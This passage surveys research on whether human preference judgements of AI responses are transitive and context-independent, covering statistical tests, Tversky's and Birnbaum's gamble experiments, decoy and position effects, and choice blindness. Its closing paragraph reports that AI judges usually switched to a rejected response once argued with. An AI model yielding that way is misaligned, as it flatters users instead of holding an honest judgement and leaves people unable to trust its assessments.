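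Suppose each response wins 60 of 100 comparisons against every response below it. Then D is 4.03 for each pair, so T is also 4.03. The critical value at the 5% level is 4.23, so the test doesn't establish a ranking. With 110 comparisons per pair and the same 60:40 splits, T is 4.43, which is enough. (The critical values are 2.95 at the 10% level and 7.29 at the 1% level.)

With 60:40 splits, 100 comparisons per pair can establish a cycle but not a ranking, because there are more ways to be wrong about a ranking. In the worst case for the test, response 3 always beats response 1, and response 2 is exactly tied with both. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, but the data will look transitive if either tied pair happens to lean the right way. The critical value has to allow for both chances of a misleading result. With only one such chance, it would be 2.71, and the 60:40 splits would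 be enough to establish a ranking.

Close preferences require far more data. Establishing the ranking takes about 425 comparisons per pair if all the observed splits are 55:45, and more than 10,000 if they are all 51:49. Some close pairs cause no difficulty, though. If responses 1 and 2 are almost tied and both clearly beat 3, D13 and D23 are both large, and the test can still establish that the triple is transitive.

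The test needs no correction for the number of triples. Toyoda proves that the worst-case chance of wrongly finding the preferences transitive is the same for three responses as for any larger number, because every triple must pass the test, including any intransitive one. The same requirement makes a true ranking harder to establish as the number of responses grows. In simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items, larger samples and clearer preferences generally made the test more likely to detect the ranking.

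For preference data, the two assumptions of its that matter are that every pair has the same number of comparisons and that all the comparisons are independent. The comparisons aren't independent if an annotator judges several pairs and their answers are related, as they would be if the annotator always preferred the shortest response. Researchers can avoid this by using only one comparison from each annotator.

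Pooling can hide individual cycles, so even a convincing ranking doesn't show that each annotator's preferences are transitive. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every win rate is then 50%. Equal scores fit these rates exactly, and so does a mixture of transitive orderings, although every annotator's preferences are circular. Detecting this requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

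### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

A developer who relies on the size of score differences needs more than a ranking, so researchers need to test the Bradley–Terry model separately. For three responses A, B and C, they can add the estimated log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then divide the sum by its standard error. The model predicts a sum of zero. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes the corresponding test for data that record the strength of each preference.

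The sample size needed depends on how badly the model fails. For the triple (0.7, 0.6, 0.65), the sum is 0.63, and about 260 comparisons per pair give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. For (0.7, 0.6, 0.75), the sum is only 0.15, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 4,700 comparisons per pair. A dataset may therefore pass the test only because it is too small to show a modest failure.

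With many responses, combining the evidence is better than testing each triangle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, add up the squared gaps between each pair's average result and the result predicted by the best-fitting scores. They simulated 30 items with 10 comparisons per pair and a cyclic component made of only two triangles. Kendall's count of circular triples detected the cyclic component 7.8% of the time, barely above a 5% false-alarm rate, while their test detected it 82% of the time. These simulated comparisons recorded strengths as well as winners. They also describe a version for win-or-lose data, but consider developing more powerful tests for such data an open problem.

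They applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and, in every season, rejected the model that gives each team a single score. But the teams involved in cycles changed a lot from season to season. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. They identified these teams from raw win rates, so noise may explain much of the turnover. They also note that rejecting the score model doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

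#### How small a failure can a test detect?

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies the limits of any test of whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. The null hypothesis is that it does. The alternative is that the true win probabilities differ from those of every Bradley–Terry model by at least a certain average amount.

Their method uses a random walk among the responses. At each step, the walker picks a rival to the current response at random and moves to it with the probability that the rival wins. Over a long walk, the walker spends more time at better responses. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when, for every compared pair, the walker moves as often in one direction as in the other.

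In the earlier example with weights of 7, 3 and 2, the walker spends 7/12 of the time at A and 3/12 at B. B beats A 30% of the time and loses 70%, so the flow from A to B is proportional to 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, and the flow from B to A is proportional to 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. If the log-odds around a triangle don't sum to zero, the flows don't balance and the walker tends to circulate in one direction. The test statistic estimates the total squared imbalance.

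When annotators have compared every pair, the smallest average failure that a test can reliably detect is proportional to

1 / √(nk)

where n is the number of responses and k is the number of comparisons per pair. Quadrupling either number halves the smallest detectable failure, but the costs differ. Going from 20 to 80 comparisons per pair among 10 responses raises the total from 900 to 3,600. Going from 10 to 40 responses with 20 comparisons per pair raises it to 15,600. For a fixed budget, a study of fewer responses with more comparisons of each pair is therefore more sensitive to this kind of average failure.

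The test requires at least two comparisons per pair because it estimates squared probabilities from how often two comparisons of the same pair have the same winner. It provides no information about pairs that nobody compared, but it doesn't need every pair. If researchers choose pairs at random, it is enough for the number of pairs to grow slightly faster than the number of responses. The formula leaves out a constant, so Makur and Singh propose finding the cut-off for a particular dataset by permutation, which compares the statistic with its values on reshuffled data.

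Comparing all pairs may be a bad plan when the sample is very small. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) studies a closely related assumption, that adding or removing other options doesn't change the relative odds of choosing between two options. It shows that any test will have a high error rate if very few comparisons are spread over all pairs, and suggests using all the comparisons on one large loop instead. A rejection would then be more credible, but if the loop passes, every other loop is still untested.

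A rejection may also come from the order in which responses are shown rather than from cycles. Makur and Singh treat "A against B" and "B against A" as different comparisons because sports teams often do better at home. Similarly, if annotators tend to favour the response that appears first, the test can reject the Bradley–Terry model even if their preferences would otherwise fit it exactly.

Makur and Singh show that a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model, proportional to 1/√n, can make its ranking differ from the ranking by Borda score. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, this departure shrinks at the same rate as the smallest one a test can detect. A model that barely passes the test may therefore rank some responses differently than their average win rates would.

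### A study that could decide the matter

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that claiming someone violates transitivity requires evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a sensible standard for psychologists who want to call a person's preferences intransitive. But a developer who trains a model on a single score relies on preferences being transitive, and should have positive evidence for that too.

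One study could address both claims. Researchers would choose 900 annotators at random from the population of interest and have each one judge all three pairs of three responses to a prompt twice, for a total of 5,400 judgements. They would randomise which pair each annotator sees first, so that the first judgements provide about 300 independent comparisons per pair. They could use these comparisons, with an equal number per pair, for both the cycle test and Toyoda's test. The other judgements would show whether each annotator's own answers are consistent with one another.

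#### Repeated judgements

A single circular set of answers may come from one slip. If annotators have strict rankings but choose wrongly 10% of the time, 9% of them will give circular answers the first time, but only 0.7%, or about six of the 900, will give the same circular answers both times. The researchers can also use the repeats to estimate the slip rate, because an annotator who slips 10% of the time will contradict their earlier answer on 18% of pairs.

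The rate has to be allowed to vary between pairs and people. An annotator who has no preference among the three responses and guesses every time will produce the same cycle twice about 3% of the time. More repetitions help separate such guessing from stable circular preferences. Birnbaum (2021) presented each choice 60 times to each person, twice in each of 30 sessions. Psychologists' models of choice error treat slips separately from preferences that change between sessions, and disagreements within a session can help distinguish the two.

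Fewer repetitions may be enough to test for a mixture of orderings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used five items, with up to 15 choices for each of the ten pairs, and checked whether each person's choice rates satisfied the triangle inequalities. Rates that broke an inequality needed a further statistical test, because a rate based on only 15 choices can easily be some way from the true probability.

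#### All pairs and a fixed context

The software should present all three pairs, even if earlier answers seem to imply the result of one. It should also hide those answers and put other prompts between the pairs, so that annotators don't just repeat a ranking they remember.

The instructions, the definition of "better" and the layout should stay the same throughout. The researchers should plan only one change, which is to swap the positions of the responses for the second judgement. An annotator who always picks the left-hand response could give circular answers the first time, but the swap would reverse the cycle. This habit therefore can't explain a cycle that stays the same after the swap.

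Each annotator also needs a permanent anonymous identifier, so that researchers can tell whether a majority cycle comes from annotators who each have circular preferences or from annotators whose preferences are transitive but differ. Randomly assigning annotators to pairs prevents the false cycles that arise when different groups judge different comparisons.

#### Many triples

One cycle of preferences among three responses can refute the claim that preferences are always consistent, but it can't show how often they are inconsistent. To estimate that, researchers need a random sample of prompts and responses and a correction for the number of tests.

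If a study has 240 triples and 300 comparisons per pair, and divides the 5% significance level equally among the triples, every majority in a cycle needs at least 181 wins. The study would find about 88% of cycles whose true majorities are all 65%, but only about 11% of those whose majorities are all 60%. To find weaker cycles, researchers could use half of the annotators to pick out suspicious triples and the other half to test only those. This also checks whether a cycle reappears in new data.

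At 5,400 judgements per triple, 240 triples would take about 1.3 million judgements. Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains that many, spread over 300,000 questions at an average of about four each.

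## Whether individual people have transitive preferences

Psychologists have looked for circular preferences in individuals since the 1950s. They mostly use simple gambles, because they can set a gamble's attributes exactly and offer the same choice many times. Seven early studies found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Amos Tversky suspected that these studies had used the wrong options, so he started from a decision rule that produces circular preferences and designed options that would identify anyone who used it.

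### How one person could have circular preferences

In Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, an employer cares much more about intelligence than about experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by no more than 3 points, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Suppose there are three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
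|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

The employer picks A over B and B over C because the IQ differences are too small to count, but picks C over A because their IQs differ by 6 points. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, considers attributes in order of importance but ignores small differences on the most important one.

Tversky's other example is a car buyer. The basic car costs $2,089, and power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 each seem worth adding. When more extras bring the price to $2,593, the buyer realises that all the extras together aren't worth $504 and would rather have the basic car.

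A person can also get into a cycle by choosing whichever option wins on more attributes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, uses gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna devised for this purpose. The prize depends on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn with equal numbers of each colour:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
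| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two colours, and Z pays more than X on two colours.

Both rules discard information, but a person who uses all the information can still have circular preferences. Suppose an annotator rates three responses for accuracy, clarity and tone. A gets 1, 2 and 3 points, B gets 2, 3 and 1, and C gets 3, 1 and 2. Compared with A, B is one point better on two attributes and two points worse on the third. If a two-point difference matters less than twice as much as a one-point difference, the two small advantages outweigh the larger disadvantage and the annotator prefers B to A. By the same reasoning, they prefer C to B and A to C.

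Tversky calls this method the additive difference model, in which a person decides how much the difference on each attribute matters, then adds up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitive preferences only if the importance of every difference is exactly proportional to its size. In that case, the model gives the same answers as totaling each option separately and comparing the totals. People who value each option separately can't have circular preferences, whatever formula they use.

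### Tversky's experiment

Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise no payment:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made a 25-cent difference in prize obvious but a 1/24 difference in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance when comparing a and e.

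Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session. Eight of them chose the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a, and Tversky invited only these eight to continue. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged all ten pairs four times per session, which gives 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. The first participant's choices show the pattern clearly:

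| Distance between the gambles | Share of choices for the bigger prize |
|---|---|
| One step | 75–85% |
| Two steps | 60–70% |
| Three steps | 40–45% |
| Four steps | 15% |

This participant usually chose a over c and c over e, but e over a. Six of the eight participants had choice rates that violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. Tversky calculated that the violations were significant for five of them. One participant described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards, but didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices.

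The number of students who met the criterion from the preliminary session depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate session with 36 other students, 13 met it. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he made the steps in prize 10 cents instead of 25.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by bar charts of intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each one ignored, and built new applicants around that threshold. About 31% of the triples in their choices were circular. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%. None of the students had noticed that their choices were circular. When shown the cycle, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but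 then called the rule a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles can occur, so these experiments provide little evidence of how common they are, and they don't show that five in eight people have circular preferences. Selecting participants doesn't undermine the test of each individual, because the choices used for selection were separate from the ones in the test.

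### Switching between rankings

Tversky's statistical test was wrong. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985, only one of the eight participants still showed a significant violation, yet over a hundred later studies cited the original result as established. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) used more accurate methods and found violations in three of the eight.

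Regenwetter and colleagues mainly object that a participant who switches between transitive rankings, like Jane with the restaurants, may still produce a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. They therefore used the triangle inequalities to test whether each participant's choice rates could come from a mixture of such rankings.

Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and a over e 15% of the time. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. This participant broke six of the inequalities, but only by amounts that chance could easily produce with 20 choices per pair. Only one of the eight participants clearly failed the test (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05).

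They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve had choice rates outside the limits, but only four were significantly outside, about as many as chance would produce. This is weak evidence about individuals, because pooling can hide cycles in each person's preferences.

Their own experiment is more relevant. Eighteen students, this time not preselected, chose between pairs of gambles from three sets of five, making 20 choices per pair. The first set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, the second had equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequalities, in both cash sets. Those 2 significant results out of 54 are fewer than a 5% test would be expected to produce by chance.

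The experiment could have missed real cycles. In simulations, the test detected 77% of 1,000 alternatives chosen at random from outside the limits, but people's actual circular preferences aren't random. Someone with circular preferences may break the inequalities only slightly, as Tversky's first participant did, or not at all.

### What choice rates can hide

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that violating weak stochastic transitivity proves little, but argues that the triangle inequality has the same weakness. The following table shows two imaginary people's judgments of three pairs in each of 100 blocks of trials.

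| Answers within a block | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

The first person's answers are transitive in every block, and the second person's are circular in every block. But both choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time. Any test based only on these rates must give the same result for both people, and the triangle inequality classifies both as transitive.

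Regenwetter and colleagues can use rates alone because they assume that every choice is independent, as if the person drew a new ranking each time. Under that assumption, the combination of answers within a block adds no information. Even someone with only the three transitive rankings would answer A over B, B over C and C over A in about 30% of blocks (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), because each answer could come from a different ranking.

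Birnbaum thinks that people keep the same preferences for a while and sometimes make mistakes. This disagreement is testable. If every choice is a new draw, people should contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions. In Birnbaum's 2021 experiment, participants changed their answer to the same choice 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% of the time between sessions. For most of them, the number of changes also grew with the gap between sessions. (Regenwetter and coauthors disputed an earlier analysis in which Birnbaum found the same problem in their data, and Birnbaum rejected their objections.)

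### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. A person truly prefers X to Y with probability p, and this preference stays fixed within a session. Each time they answer, they give the wrong answer with probability e. If they see the same choice twice in a session, then

P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

The second equation doesn't contain p, so the contradiction rate alone determines the error rate. Suppose a person goes through 100 sessions and chooses X both times in 57, Y both times in 25, and one of each in 18. A contradiction rate of 18% means an error rate of 10%. The first equation then gives p = 0.7, so the person truly preferred X in about 70 sessions. If every answer had been an independent draw with the same overall rate for X, about 45 sessions would have contained a contradiction.

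A test of transitivity compares three options in pairs. The three pairs allow eight patterns of true preference, of which six are transitive and two are circular. The model estimates how common each pattern is and a separate error rate for each pair. Researchers then refit it without the two circular patterns and check whether the fit becomes significantly worse. Asking about each pair twice makes the test sensitive. With error rates of 10%, a person with a true cycle gives the same circular answers twice in 53% of sessions, compared with the 0.7% calculated earlier for a person with a strict ranking.

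Because each pair has its own error rate, the model can also correctly identify people's preferences as transitive when they violate the triangle inequality only because they find some pairs harder to judge. But it treats any change of mind within a session as error. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a person who misunderstands an option in the same way twice appears to have a true preference.

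### What repeated judgements have found

The early results favoured transitivity. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested 1,405 people and found very few with systematic cycles. Birnbaum (2010) found few individuals whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum disagreed with Regenwetter's group about method, but in 2011 they agreed that the evidence for circular preferences was weak.

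Butler and Pogrebna's gambles gave different results. They asked 100 people to judge 11 triples of the X, Y and Z kind twice. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing cycles in three of the triples, with estimated shares of 51%, 34% and 38% of participants. The average share over all 11 triples was 18%. In these cycles, people preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, which is the opposite of what they would prefer if they chose whichever option wins more often. Regret theory predicts this direction because it gives large differences extra weight.

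The 51% came from the triple shown earlier, with prizes in pounds. The true-and-error model fits those answers badly, so the exact figure is doubtful. But in the raw answers from the first round, 59 of the 100 people gave the same cycle, and 26 of them repeated all of it in the second round. The first-round majorities were 77% for Y over X, 75% for Z over Y, and 85% for X over Z. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle and each exceeds two thirds, which rules out both a single score and a mixture of orderings.

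The cycle also weakened in the second round. Between rounds, participants had to rank the three gambles, which forced them to choose a transitive order. In the second round, the majorities were 66%, 50% and 59%, and only 39 people gave the circular answers. The ranking task may have made people more consistent, or they may simply have changed their minds.

Birnbaum's 2021 experiment tested whether a few people have circular preferences all the time or many have them occasionally. It used four of Butler and Pogrebna's triples, chosen because they had produced the most cycles. Of 22 students, 7 had significant cycles in at least one triple, and about 14% of all true preference patterns were circular. But for 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive.

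The students differed widely. One had circular preferences about 95% of the time. Another often followed a transitive ranking at first but gave the same circular answers to all four triples in each of the last eight sessions. The second student's overall choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality in every triple, so a test based on rates would have missed an obvious cycle.

Five students usually chose the "safer" of two gambles even when it could never pay more than the other. Their preferences in the main triples of gambles were almost perfectly transitive because they followed a simple rule of avoiding risk. Similarly, an annotator who always picks the shorter response will look consistent without reading either one.

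Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's original gamble data with four replications, for a total of 116 people. In their main model, the log-odds of choosing the bigger prize change by the same amount with each step between the gambles. For Tversky's first participant, the model predicts choosing the bigger prize 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time when the gambles are one, two, three and four steps apart, which is close to the actual choices. A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity best explained the choices of 34 or 41 of the 116 people, depending on the statistical method. For 18 or 27 people, the best model also violated the triangle inequalities.

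The gradual model usually fitted better than one with a sharp threshold, as in a lexicographic semiorder. This suggests that people with these cycles don't ignore small differences completely. They seem to weigh both attributes, but give more weight to the chance of winning as the options get further apart.

In four of the studies, researchers could use one set of choices to predict who would violate transitivity in another. Under one of the statistical methods, 19 of the 29 people predicted to violate transitivity did so, compared with 4 of the 31 people who weren't. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a difference. But a person who regularly switches between the same transitive rankings would also repeat the violation, and Ranyard and colleagues can't rule this out because they used only choice rates. Birnbaum's evidence is more direct because it includes people who repeat a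 whole cycle within one session.

### From gambles to AI responses

These experiments show that some people have circular preferences, but the rates of cycles probably don't carry over to AI responses, because the researchers designed the options to produce them. In Tversky's gambles, the prize falls by a fixed step each time the chance of winning rises, so every choice involves a trade-off. But one response to a prompt is often more accurate, clearer and better organised than another, so almost any decision rule picks it. Cycles are more likely among responses that have different strengths but similar overall quality.

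On the other hand, AI responses have many more attributes than a gamble with one prize and one probability. Under Tversky's theorem, an annotator who compares responses attribute by attribute will have transitive preferences among all possible responses only if they weigh every difference in exact proportion to its size. That seems unlikely for accuracy, where a small error may hardly matter and a slightly larger one may make the answer useless. The theorem doesn't show how often the resulting cycles would appear among the responses an AI model actually writes.

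Tversky also argued that the way options are displayed affects how people choose. Showing the options one at a time encourages people to form an overall impression of each, and choosing by overall impression is always transitive. Showing the attributes one at a time encourages people to compare the options on each attribute, which can produce cycles. Reading two long responses in turn seems closer to the first case. A form that asks which response is more accurate, then which is clearer, and then which is better overall seems closer to the second.

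Long responses also make it harder to tell cycles from mistakes. Students in Birnbaum's experiment could judge 26 pairs of gambles in a few minutes. If an annotator needs four minutes to compare two responses, judging three pairs 60 times each would take 12 hours, and they would soon remember their earlier answers. Annotators may also miss the same factual error every time they read a response, and under the true-and-error model this repeated mistake would count as a preference for the response with the error.

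Researchers can avoid most of the repetition by studying a group. The group version of the model needs only two judgements of each pair per person, as in Butler and Pogrebna's study. It estimates what share of people have each preference pattern, but it can't reliably identify which individuals have circular preferences.

For a developer who fits one score to everyone's comparisons, that share may matter less than whether the cycles run in the same direction. Opposite cycles can cancel out in the pooled data. But in Butler and Pogrebna's triple, most people's first answers formed the same cycle, so the majority preference was cyclic too. Something similar could happen with AI responses if annotators share a habit, such as ignoring small differences in accuracy when one response is much easier to read.

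Most annotators with intransitive preferences would never find out that they had them. As Tversky observed, people who choose one option over another usually don't compare the rejected option with later ones, so they rarely face the choice that would complete a cycle.

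## How context changes a preference

The experiments with gambles kept the display and instructions the same for every choice, but annotation tasks vary. Annotators may see two responses or four, in different orders, and may have to choose one or rate each. Context independence requires that the preference between two responses stay the same across these variations.

Context independence is separate from transitivity. Suppose an annotator ranks A above B above C when the instructions mention accuracy first, and C above B above A when they mention tone first. Both rankings are transitive, but every preference reverses when the instructions change. Conversely, an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A under every version of the instructions meets context independence but violates transitivity.

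In pooled data, a failure of context independence can look like a failure of transitivity. If the first form is used to compare A with B and B with C, and the second to compare C with A, the dataset can contain a cycle even though the annotator's preferences are transitive on each form.

### Two conditions with one name

Two different conditions share the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

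In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition on how people's choices can change when the set of options changes. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever else is available. If people choose A twice as often as B from a pair, they must also choose A twice as often as B from a set of ten.

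Kenneth Arrow's condition is about what happens when people's rankings change but the options stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires the group's comparison of two options to depend only on how individuals compare those two. The Borda score broke this condition in the earlier example, although nobody had added or removed an option. If a single annotator picks A over B but switches to B when C is also shown, Luce's condition may fail, but Arrow's doesn't apply because there is no group.

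Luce's condition implies the Bradley–Terry model. If each response's weight is the probability that people choose it from the full set, and no weight is zero, then under Luce's condition the odds in any pair equal the ratio of the two weights, as Bradley–Terry requires. The converse doesn't hold, because win rates from pairs may fit Bradley–Terry perfectly even if a third response on the screen would have changed the odds. A dataset of pairs can't be used to test whether a third response would have that effect.

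### Adding a third response

The best-known effect of a third option is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as a reversal between two options after the arrival of a decoy, which is worse than one of them in every way but not worse than the other. Suppose an annotator scores three responses:

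| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| Decoy | 8 | 4 |

A beats the decoy on both attributes, while B beats it only on clarity. The paper shows that the effect can arise if people combine the options' ranks on each attribute, much as the Borda score combines voters' rankings. Suppose the annotator weights accuracy at 40% and clarity at 60%. With only A and B shown, A's average rank is 1.6 and B's is 1.4, so B wins. Adding the decoy pushes B to third on accuracy, which raises its average rank to 1.8. A's is still 1.6, so A now wins.

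*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two related effects. In the compromise effect, extreme options make a middle one more attractive, as when a one-line answer and an essay make a paragraph look sensible. In the similarity effect, an option loses appeal when a similar one appears beside it.

Research on these effects comes largely from marketing and cognitive science, so their size for AI responses is uncertain. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) tested AI judges with a method that would also work for people. It checks whether a judge prefers response A to B when the third response is C, but B to A when the third is D, with A and B in the same positions both times. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives* (2026) reports a similar test of an AI system that sorted bank customers' questions by type. Every added option changed the odds between the correct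 answer and its main rival. This was not attraction, because an option similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer. Near-copies changed the top choice 15% of the time, compared with 5–6% for other additions.

#### Near-duplicates

Xu and colleagues use pets to illustrate the problem with near-copies. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If a chatbot offers the answers "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. If it also offers "feline", dog lovers have no reason to switch, so the realistic shares are 50% for dog and 25% each for cat and feline. The ratio of dog to cat rises from 1 to 2, which breaks Luce's condition. A model that obeys the condition and treats cat and feline as equally good has to predict one third for each of the three answers.

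In this example, no one's preferences change between screens, and every dog lover prefers "dog" to "cat" on both. So the pooled probabilities can violate Luce's condition even when each person's preferences don't depend on context.

AI models often write several similar answers to the same prompt, and these can split the votes of people who prefer that kind of answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and they choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. If the majority splits evenly, the two popular answers get 30% each and the other gets 40%. A reward model that assumes Luce's condition then scores the less popular kind higher by log(4/3), or 0.29. With one answer of each kind, the same people's choices would put the popular kind ahead by log(3/2), or 0.41.

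Xu and colleagues reproduced this with answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The AI model GPT-4 acted as the annotator and chose its own, more informative answers over those of the older GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases, but one trained on sets of four answers, three of them from GPT-4, did worse than guessing. Splitting 70% three ways leaves each GPT-4 answer with about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on either.

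Asking people to rank all the answers instead of picking a favourite would avoid this failure, because in the 60:40 example 60% of people would rank both popular answers above the third.

### Which response comes first

Even when annotators compare only two responses, the order may affect which one they prefer. In the dataset released with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Annotators may favour whatever they read last, but stronger AI models may also have written more of the second responses. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

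In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four AI models in side-by-side panels and then rank them. They randomised which model appeared in which panel, so each panel would have come top 25% of the time if position had no effect. The last panel came top 28.6% of the time, and the other three between 23.2% and 24.1%.

Position can matter more on a long list. In August 2009 the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began showing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random.

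Randomising the order makes a small position bias fairly harmless, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose people would prefer A to B 70% of the time without any bias, and the better position multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.19, which is roughly the advantage of the last panel in *PRISM-X*. Averaged over both orders, A still wins 69.9% of the time. If the better position multiplied the odds by 4 instead, A would win 64% of the time, and its lead in score would shrink from 0.85 to 0.56.

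### Rating and choosing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people may choose one option yet give a higher number to the one they rejected. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar conflicts in judgements of AI responses. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same 500 pairs, and the two methods disagreed on 59% of the pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs, although that is about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner.

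Some of these reversals probably reflect differences between people. Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and choices independently, and an annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only the annotator or only the majority called a tie.

*PRISM-X* compares ratings and rankings that the same person gave for the same four conversations. The highest-rated model also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness rather than the change of question, but participants didn't rank the models twice, so we can't tell how much. Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model people spoke to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals agreed with people's stated favourites only 30–39% of the time.

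Ratings and pairwise choices can differ without contradicting each other. When two responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, as we would expect if a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences. People also use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that one annotator gave scores of 1 or 5 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. The experts agreed with one another more in pairwise choices than in ratings.

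The feedback format can also affect which AI model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices between responses, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged by choosing between responses, the choice-trained model's picks beat a reference model's responses 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the rating-trained model's picks. When people gave ratings instead, the rating-trained model's picks did slightly better.

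### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone secretly changed their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from an Anthropic dataset. After some choices, they saw the response they had selected on a new page and were asked to justify it in writing. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

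Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a careful answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained errors.

The swap experiment is limited evidence that preferences are unstable. Participants never judged the same pair again, so it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, because the page showed one response without its label. Their justification fitted the response they had originally chosen in 34.5% of the swaps and clearly fitted the one swapped in in only 21%. Most of the rest were too vague to tell. The result does suggest that a written justification, which some datasets collect, is a poor check on whether a label records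 what the annotator wanted.

AI judges had a different weakness. When Wu told 15 of them that they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But when Wu argued for the rejected response and asked them to reconsider, the typical judge switched to it about 91% of the time.

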